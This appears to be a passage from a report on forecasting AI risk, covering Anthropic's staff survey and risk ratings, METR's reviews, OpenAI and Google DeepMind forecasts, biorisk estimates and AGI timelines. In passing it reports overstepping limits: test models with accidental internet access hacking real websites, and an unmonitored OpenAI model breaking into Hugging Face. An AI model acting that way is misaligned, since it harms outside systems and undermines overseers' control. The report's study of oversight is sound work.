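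If outsiders expect to lose to employees, however, they will trade less or demand better prices, and a researcher who has worked out something useful from public evidence will find fewer people to bet against. An AI company also has good reason to ban its employees from making these trades, because the trades can reveal its plans to competitors. An employee with a large bet might also have a reason to delay a release, or to keep quiet about a safety problem until the contract settles.

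Kalshi's rules bar employees of The New York Times and anyone with important non-public information from trading on the pause contract. If everyone obeys, the people best placed to know whether a lab is about to stop training for safety reasons can't influence the price, so it reflects what outsiders can gather from the news.

Enforcement is harder on Polymarket, where an account may be visible to outsiders only as a string of characters. To study the site's users, Pew Research Center (2026) collected their digital wallet addresses from recent trades on ten events, including the contract on the best AI model at the end of April. A wallet's trades are public, but they don't show whether its owner works at OpenAI. Schwarz told Collier that Polymarket was unlikely to adopt the insider trading rules of ordinary financial markets anytime soon.

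Even if many insiders traded, market prices would be more informative about the next week than about the next decade. An engineer at an AI company can know a release date for certain, but nobody there knows with similar certainty whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. Employees' views on that question might still be better informed than most people's. Someone would have to ask them directly, and the AI companies are in the best position to do so.

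## Anthropic's staff survey and risk reports

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical employees whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could soon do the job of a junior researcher. Anthropic used their answers as the main evidence for its finding that the risk from automated research was very low. The employees had used the model at work, an advantage few bettors or survey panelists have, but they also worked for the company whose safeguards depended on their answers.

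### How a judgment becomes a safeguard

Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the policy worked when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One internal team tested the model and wrote a report, and another criticized the report. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then made the decision. They had not established that Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule it out, so Anthropic released the model with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

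To make a decision like this, a company needs an answer about one model and one capability before the release date. A forecast of extinction by 2100 wouldn't help it choose between two levels of security. The policy also requires stricter safeguards when doubt remains, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want weaker ones. That is sensible for safety, but it makes a confident finding that the model lacks the capability valuable to the company.

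In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing a risk report every three to six months. They cover all its models, including those only employees can use. The February *Risk Report* (2026) gave the following ratings.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organizations | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
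| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gave no probabilities or end dates for these ratings, and wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research. One reader could take "very low" to mean one in a thousand while another took it to mean one in a million, and nobody could use a scoring rule to tell which was right.

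### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic worries that AI able to do most research could upset the balance of power between countries, or cause unlimited harm if it had dangerous goals. The company uses AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it knows that kind of research best. By February, it had few tests left that could rule out this ability. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set. On another, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test couldn't rule out equivalence, though it didn't show that the model could do the job either.

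Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey. The company asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6, given better tools and supporting software, had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. Respondents said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the context about the organization needed to set priorities.

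The same employees also estimated how much the model had raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic could have given a very different impression by leading with that figure. It noted that earlier surveys of its heaviest users had produced higher estimates. This time it had included infrastructure and maintenance staff to make the group more representative.

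The result became unanimous only after Anthropic followed up with five of the 16 employees, who had at first chosen something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Anthropic concluded that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 employees below 50% and one without an answer.

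Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a result even if every correction is right. If two of the other 11 employees had also misread the question, but had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, Anthropic would have corrected only the mistakes that made the model look capable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

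METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen the lowest option. If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have nudged people toward "no." According to the form, the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required the next safety level. The key question was in a table headed with a reference to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months." The group was also so small that, even if the 15 had been a random sample of technical staff and 18% of the staff disagreed, there would be a 5% chance of getting no dissenters.

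METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. When METR did its review, the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field, and METR's own tests supported the same conclusion. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the published evidence.

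The employees' three-month forecast seems to have been right, but it was about only one model. By May, Anthropic had a much stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the survey nor METR's review covered. Asking what the company's best model would be able to do three months later would have been more useful for planning safeguards. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing any researcher completely. Every respondent could truthfully have answered "no" even if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments, as long as people chose the direction.

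### A new threshold in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. The company had revised its policy four times since February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among several changes. The new threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution to research. This is closer to METR's concern about acceleration, but the February and August findings are therefore answers to different questions.

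The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the August findings in detail (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. It most fears that AI research could become self-reinforcing and, within a year, produce gains equivalent to multiplying computing power by between a thousand and ten billion. Even a thousandfold gain would mean a doubling about every five weeks.

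Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, built from technical problems its staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and the company left out those that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is the company's own judgment, as the 0.6 cutoff had been in February. Opus 4.6 had scored above that cutoff, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model could do a junior researcher's job.

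In February, none of the staff surveyed ended up saying that AI would probably be able to replace a junior researcher within three months. By the summer, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that it might replace junior employees within several months. There was less evidence for other fields, and the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview.

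Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. The company was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was also finding these capabilities harder to measure.

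### Why "very low" became "low"

In August Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a misaligned model, one that acts on goals or motives its makers would reject, causes a catastrophe. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, the company attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The category had also changed somewhat, from sabotage to misalignment in high-stakes settings, but Anthropic didn't give that as the reason.

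Some of those incidents involved Anthropic's own models. In one of its tests, models were accidentally given internet access and hacked real websites three times. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but it no longer trusted them enough to use that rating.

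Those arguments divide the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic describes the inputs to this formula in words, not numbers. It considers the broad, unknown kind "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. One reader might take those phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% of the potential harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%. Both readers accept Anthropic's assessment, but the second reader's estimate of the risk is more than seven times the first's.

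Anthropic also decided in August that it should have rated one risk "low" rather than "very low" in February. Over 11 months, contractors had 133 million chats with its models while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Insiders could have discovered the gap before February, but nobody had looked. Outsiders had almost no chance of finding it.

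### Forecasts that anyone can check

Anthropic has publicly forecast when powerful AI will arrive, but most of its risk ratings cover the danger from its existing models, including any harm they might do by corrupting later ones. The company and the people it consulted have made only a few forecasts specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Deadline | Stated confidence | Result by early December 2026 |
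|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 will not be able to replace an entry-level researcher | About May 2026 | More than 50% | No credible sign that it could |
| Anthropic's own method for defeating its chemical and biological weapons filters will match its outside testers | January 1, 2027 | "Moderate" | Anthropic reported success in October |
| A general-purpose chip will reliably convert biological information into digital form (one interviewee's view) | 2029 to 2031 | None | Open |
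| Future models will meet the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress | None | None | Open |

The forecast about filters comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), and the company met its target almost three months early. If "moderate confidence" meant 60%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.16, and if it meant 80%, the score is 0.04. Either score would be weak evidence of Anthropic's ability to forecast risk, because the company could affect the outcome by working harder and judged the result itself.

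The forecast about future models had the largest consequences. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the fall of 2026, and told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

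This was a better use of staff knowledge than the February survey, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for proof may be too late. But Anthropic gave no date or probability for future models doubling the pace, so it will be hard to show later that the forecast was wrong. Even the dated Metaculus forecast for Level 4 may be hard to score, because Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds.

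### What employees know and what they stand to lose

Anthropic's employees see models months before anyone else, and some models, such as Model 2, may never reach the public. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal measurements, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

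*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Anthropic's late September estimate of at least 1.5 was closer to what METR found than these outside experts' expectations were. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

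Employees who know more still have an incentive to give a convenient answer. If an employee owns $2 million in company shares and a delayed release would reduce their value by 1%, the delay would cost that employee $20,000. Anthropic has not described any reward for accuracy in the February survey, and employees can't legally profit from their inside knowledge on Kalshi, which bans trading on important inside information. But one person's answer was unlikely to delay a release, so the financial pressure on each respondent was probably weak. Managers who write the questions and interpret the answers have more influence over the result and often own more shares.

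Crossing a threshold also creates work. Anthropic planned to log and analyze all its critical AI development, pursue ambitious new security research, and systematically check its models for dangerous goals by the time they reached the threshold for automated research. But it had already agreed to do some of the work required by an earlier threshold. For every model more capable than Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage report that met the stricter standard, so that compliance wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability (Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*). A "no" from the 16 employees therefore saved the company less work than it otherwise would have.

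A company's financial interest can also favor high estimates. Investors may pay more for a company whose AI is speeding up its own research. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose a threshold it expects to cross, because it can be sued for hiding an important risk. Anthropic's statement to investors may partly reflect both motives as well as the evidence.

Anthropic's forecasts haven't been consistently self-serving. In 2025 the company adopted stricter safeguards for Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and in August 2026 it raised its own risk rating and disclosed embarrassing failures. Still, the survey's known flaws mostly made Opus 4.6 look less capable, and METR later disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5,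 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe they had.

That disagreement is narrower than it sounds. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes speeds on both sides of a doubling, and the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But AI may already have been speeding up research during METR's comparison period, which would make its total effect larger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed. A reasonable employee with no shares could have reached either conclusion.

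### How independent the reviewers were

METR's 2026 reviews gave outsiders increasing access to Anthropic, but the company kept some control over what they could publish. Three documents describe the arrangements: METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026); Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026); and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

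| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of February's automated research section (May) | The report, the survey questions and some internal documents | Could veto publication or remove sensitive material; removed nothing |
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic's own information, plus a few tests over 10 business days | Could edit the summary |
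| Review of August's misalignment section (October) | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; removed nothing |
| Study of research acceleration (November) | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR tested Mythos 5.1 without pay, which removes one conflict of interest. But it still needs Anthropic's cooperation to see the next model, and a reviewer might soften its criticism to keep that access. METR's published criticism suggests that this hasn't stopped it from objecting. It called the February evidence inadequate, and Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the survey in response.

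Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August misalignment assessment, and Claude raised concerns about the evidence. An AI model can find errors in a long document, but a model from the family being assessed is hardly an independent reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

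Outside review worked best on problems like the miscounted answer, where METR could compare Anthropic's public statement with the underlying record. It works less well when the evidence is ambiguous and the public can't see it. Much of what METR saw in the fall had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning how to build AI faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence means.

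## Forecasts made for OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how dangerous its future models would become, so that it could build safeguards before it needed them. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly rates the risk from models it already has. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also hired outside forecasters and published some of the results.

### OpenAI's promise of lead time

Shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team whose job included forecasting catastrophic risks. That December, the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, told a US Senate forum that the company would predict how these risks would develop "so that we can develop safety and security mitigations ahead of time" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

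Twelve days later, OpenAI (2023) adopted its first Preparedness Framework. The framework rated risks from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. A forecast could trigger safeguards by itself. If OpenAI expected a model to reach high risk, it had to tighten security by then to keep anyone from stealing the model and removing its protections. If it expected critical risk, it had to have protections ready that would lower the risk to high.

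The framework didn't specify how likely a crossing had to be before these rules applied, or how far ahead the team should look, so companies could act on different forecasts and all claim to have followed it. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and the team sees a 30% chance that a model will need it within that time. A company that acts only on forecasts above 50% will do nothing, and accepts a 30% chance of being caught unprepared. A company that acts at 10% will start work now, and seven times out of ten it will finish earlier than necessary.

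OpenAI also never promised to publish these forecasts. It planned to show the team's reports to its board and, with some parts removed, to employees. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the lack of a public forecast whether the team kept its promise.

The version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 gives forecasts a much smaller role, as a comparison with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes clear.

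| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose of forecasts | Lead time for safety and security measures | None in general |
| Who makes them | The Preparedness team | No team named |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to an advisory group, executives and the board | No monthly report |
| What starts early work on safeguards | A forecast of high or critical risk | A model that "appears likely" to cross a threshold |

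The new version still required OpenAI to start work before formally deciding that a model was dangerous, and to give extra protection during development to models it forecast would reach the critical level. But it no longer required anyone to produce forecasts on a schedule. OpenAI's list of 12 key changes included less emphasis on safety drills but did not mention the monthly report or the reduced role of forecasts.

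The new version also narrowed the subjects that OpenAI tracked most closely. In 2023 the company had run a contest for ideas about how someone might misuse AI, offering each of the ten best entrants $25,000 in credits for using its models. About 70% of entrants emphasized persuasion, including online radicalization and political influence. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because it didn't meet the new criteria. One criterion was severity, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Forecasters could therefore answer every question under the new framework without addressing persuasion.

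### How much warning OpenAI had

In February 2025, OpenAI released a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for its deep research tool. The card said that OpenAI expected models in the "near future" to cross its threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. OpenAI outlined its preparations in June, and in July it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it required above that threshold. The warning was useful because it came about five months before that release. It is hard to score, however, because it gave no date and because OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

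OpenAI seems to have had less warning about cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. A model at the critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was confident that the model met this threshold.

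OpenAI didn't mention an earlier forecast for Astra in its August announcements. Employees may have made one privately, but the safeguards were not ready. The company paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, an interruption that a good forecast is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the paused projects were still on hold on August 18.

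In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, when Astra already existed. The prediction was wrong, though OpenAI had given no probability or date.

Another misjudgment had more serious consequences. In July 2026, a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In its own account, OpenAI adds that it had concentrated its monitoring on the projects it considered riskiest.

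Low forecasts of a model's abilities can save a company money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If a group of models costs $10 million to run, deciding that they don't need monitoring saves about $2 million. There is no evidence that this saving influenced OpenAI's judgment, and an honest mistake would explain the breach just as well.

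It is also unclear who now does the forecasting. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team still exists.

### Forecasts for regulators

Governments may get companies to make forecasts that they would not otherwise share. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to show how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

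The legal definition of a disaster is much broader than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal definition, covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but probably not under the *Preparedness Framework*. Regulators have therefore changed which harms OpenAI estimates without funding the estimates.

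The European code goes further than California's law and calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the framework it keeps under the code, so European officials could see more detailed forecasts than the public does.

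### The GPT-4 forecasts

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired forecasters to consider whether the launch would speed up the AI race. The company worried that competitors would neglect safety as they hurried to catch up. According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked the forecasters how changing the timing of the launch, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration. The system card describes them only as expert forecasters.

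The forecasters predicted that delaying the release another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI published the direction of these effects but no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to slow the race barely or greatly. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14 without the additional delay. Anthropic released its Claude model the same day, and Google announced that developers would get access to one of its language models. Both companies must have been preparing these releases for some time, so GPT-4 can't have caused them, although the success of ChatGPT a few months earlier may have. Competition intensified over the following years, but nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited until September, so nobody can score the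 forecasts, which were conditional on that delay.

The commission is still some evidence that a company can pay for forecasts and get an unwelcome answer. OpenAI would have lost revenue and part of its lead by delaying six months, and it published the finding anyway. It had already spent months on safety work before the launch, and executives could reasonably have concluded that waiting longer would help too little, but outsiders can't judge whether they were right without the numbers.

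### Google DeepMind's dated forecasts

Google DeepMind asked questions whose answers were easier to check. Its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, introduced tests of whether a model could manipulate people, hack computers, spread copies of itself and reason about its own situation. The company gave the tests to its Gemini 1.0 models and found no strong dangerous capabilities, but did see some early warning signs.

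It also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when a model would first get high scores. Their median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability. This horizon of about one to five years left time to prepare safeguards and would still let the company learn fairly soon how accurate the forecasters were.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks under the company's safety policy, but not the full capability threshold. The Hugging Face breach in 2026 was more direct evidence that AI could hack real systems. Both fit the forecasters' expectation that some dangerous capabilities would arrive in the second half of the decade, but neither resolves the original questions, which were about scores on particular tests.

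Google DeepMind later released several of the tests, so other researchers can run them on new models. The hacking tests are relatively cheap to repeat, but the persuasion tests need human volunteers to talk to the model, so somebody has to pay for a new experiment before those forecasts can be scored. A client that wants a public record of the forecasts' accuracy should set aside money for this when it commissions them.

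The forecasters told Google DeepMind when to be ready, but they did not estimate how many people might die.

### Google's internal markets

Google has also had its own employees make forecasts. In 2005 it set up an internal prediction market where staff traded with play money and could win prizes. Many questions were about the business, such as whether a product would launch on time. Others were just for fun, but they attracted employees who might then trade on the business questions too.

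Google in effect used questions about entertainment to draw employees to questions about work. Unlike a betting exchange, it earned no fees from the popular questions, so it gained only if employees moved on to the work ones. A drawback is that employees who win a lot of play money by predicting films can then use it to move the price on a product launch, where their skill may not carry over.

Google's prediction market provides some of the best evidence on how employment affects forecasts. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that Google's employees overestimated the chance of outcomes that would be good for the company. New employees were especially likely to bet on good outcomes, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. Employees who sat near one another also tended to make similar trades, so forecasts from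 a hundred employees may contain much less independent information than forecasts from a hundred strangers.

These findings don't prove that salaries or shares caused the optimism. Optimistic people may be more likely to join a fast-growing company, and a rising share price can lift anyone's mood. The bias also shrank over time. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examined markets at Google, Ford and a third company and found that more experienced traders bet against the errors. The markets' forecasts had squared errors up to 25% lower than those of experts at the three companies.

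An AI company could use such a market to forecast when its next model will cross a capability threshold. Employees would give precise probabilities, and those who doubted the official view could say so without confronting a manager. But it is unclear how optimism would affect the forecasts. An employee proud of the company might expect its models to improve quickly, which would raise a forecast of capability, or might trust its safeguards too much, which would lower a forecast of harm. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid questions about harm, since a recorded 30% chance of serious harm could become evidence in a lawsuit.

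### A public study of AI and biological risk

Outsiders can't check most of the Forecasting Research Institute's advice to AI companies, but confidentiality makes some useful questions possible. A company can show forecasters the test results of an unreleased model, or ask in detail about a weapon that the people running a public website would refuse to discuss.

The institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* in 2025. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, through an attack or an accident. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without the further AI progress the study described, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

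A difference of 1.2 percentage points sounds small, but it adds up. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 3.0%

at the lower rate, and

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰ ≈ 14.0%

at the higher one. Experts also thought that safeguards could undo most of the increase. If governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers protected their models against misuse, the median annual estimate fell to 0.4%.

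Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but it had probably already done so. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, performed about as well as the best human team.

Anyone who accepts both the test result and the experts' conditional forecast should now use the 1.5% estimate, unless new safeguards have reduced it. The experts themselves might disagree, because after learning that a model passed a virology test so early, they may decide that the test was easier than it looked or that written advice matters less than laboratory skill. The best way to find out is to tell them the result and ask them again.

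The study also connects capabilities to deaths, which company thresholds usually don't. Its figures could help in deciding how much to spend on each safeguard.

### How selective publication misleads

A company can mislead the public with sincere forecasts by choosing which ones to release. Suppose it asks five people for the chance that its next model will be able to carry out a major cyberattack, and they answer 4%, 8%, 15%, 25% and 48%. The average is 20%, but if the company publishes only the three lowest, the published average is 9%. A reader who checks whether each published forecast is sincere will find that it is, and so won't detect the selection.

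Selective publication can also make a forecaster's record look better than it is. Suppose a team makes 20 predictions, each with 70% confidence, and 14 come true, so the team is perfectly calibrated. If the client later lets the team publish 12 of the successes and only two of the failures, 86% of the published predictions came true, and the team will look underconfident. A forecasting organization that describes only its most successful projects creates a similar problem, even if it left the others out because they were confidential.

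Readers can sometimes learn from a company's silence. Imagine that a high and a low forecast are equally likely, and that a company publishes 90% of its low forecasts but only 30% of its high ones. If it commissions a forecast and publishes nothing, the chance that the forecast was high is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%

This works only if readers know the forecast exists and have some idea of how the company chooses, but for most private commissions they know neither.

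Selective publication doesn't always make AI look safer. A company that wants to impress investors could publish forecasts of rapid progress, and a safety charity could publish its most worrying results. There are also good reasons to withhold a forecast, since a detailed account of how a model might help an attacker could itself help one.

A company could make selection easier to detect while keeping the details secret. Before each forecast comes in, the company could give an outside auditor the question and its resolution date. The auditor could then report every year how many forecasts the company had commissioned, how many it had published and how accurate each group had been. The public would know whether the published forecasts were typical without learning the secret questions.

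## Forecasts of AGI compared across funding models

Foundation-funded forecasters, surveyed researchers, bettors and an AI company have all predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, will arrive. Their dates range from late 2026 to 2116. The groups have different sources of funding, but they also define AGI differently, made their predictions at different times and rely on different judges to decide whether AGI has arrived.

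The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the Metaculus forecast dates as of February. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces a Kalshi contract with its April prices, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the equivalent Polymarket contract with its June prices. Anthropic made its prediction in March 2025, in written advice to the White House on AI policy.

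| Forecast | Payer | What has to happen | Who decides | Who answered | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Mainly Coefficient Giving | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | A majority of the panel | AI experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
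| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Mainly Coefficient Giving | One system passes a set of language, exam and video game tests | Metaculus staff | Volunteers | February 2026 | February 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | Mainly Coefficient Giving | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | Metaculus staff | Volunteers | February 2026 | July 2033 |
| Kalshi | Bettors, through fees | OpenAI announces AGI | OpenAI's own statement | Bettors | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
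| Polymarket | Bettors, through fees | OpenAI announces AGI | Press reports, with a vote if someone disputes the result | Bettors | June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Machines outperform people at every task | Nobody | Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 (2116 for every occupation) |
| Anthropic | The company | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and works alone for days or weeks | Nobody | The company | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

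The panel's 2050 looks close to the 2047 from AI Impacts, but the two dates aren't comparable. Experts gave 2050 as the median year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all, which they considered 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.80 × 50% = 40%

The same calculation gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. Still, reporting that the panel expects AGI by 2050 puts its forecast about seven years too early.

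### What bettors on OpenAI are forecasting

The Kalshi contract pays out if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. The rules contain no test or definition of AGI, and OpenAI is the only source that can verify the result, so traders have to predict what the company will say about itself.

The chance of an announcement depends on the ability and on the company's willingness to claim it:

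P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Two traders can disagree widely about the chance of AGI before 2030 and still pay the same price for a contract on whether OpenAI will announce it. One might give AGI a 10% chance, and put the chance of an announcement at 90% if AGI exists and 39% if it doesn't. The overall chance of an announcement is then about 44%, which matches the contract's April price. The other might give AGI a 60% chance, and put the chance of an announcement at 70% if AGI exists and 5% if it doesn't, which also comes to 44%.

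The panel's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. They and the traders may simply disagree about the timing, but some traders probably also expect OpenAI to announce AGI before most experts would accept that it exists.

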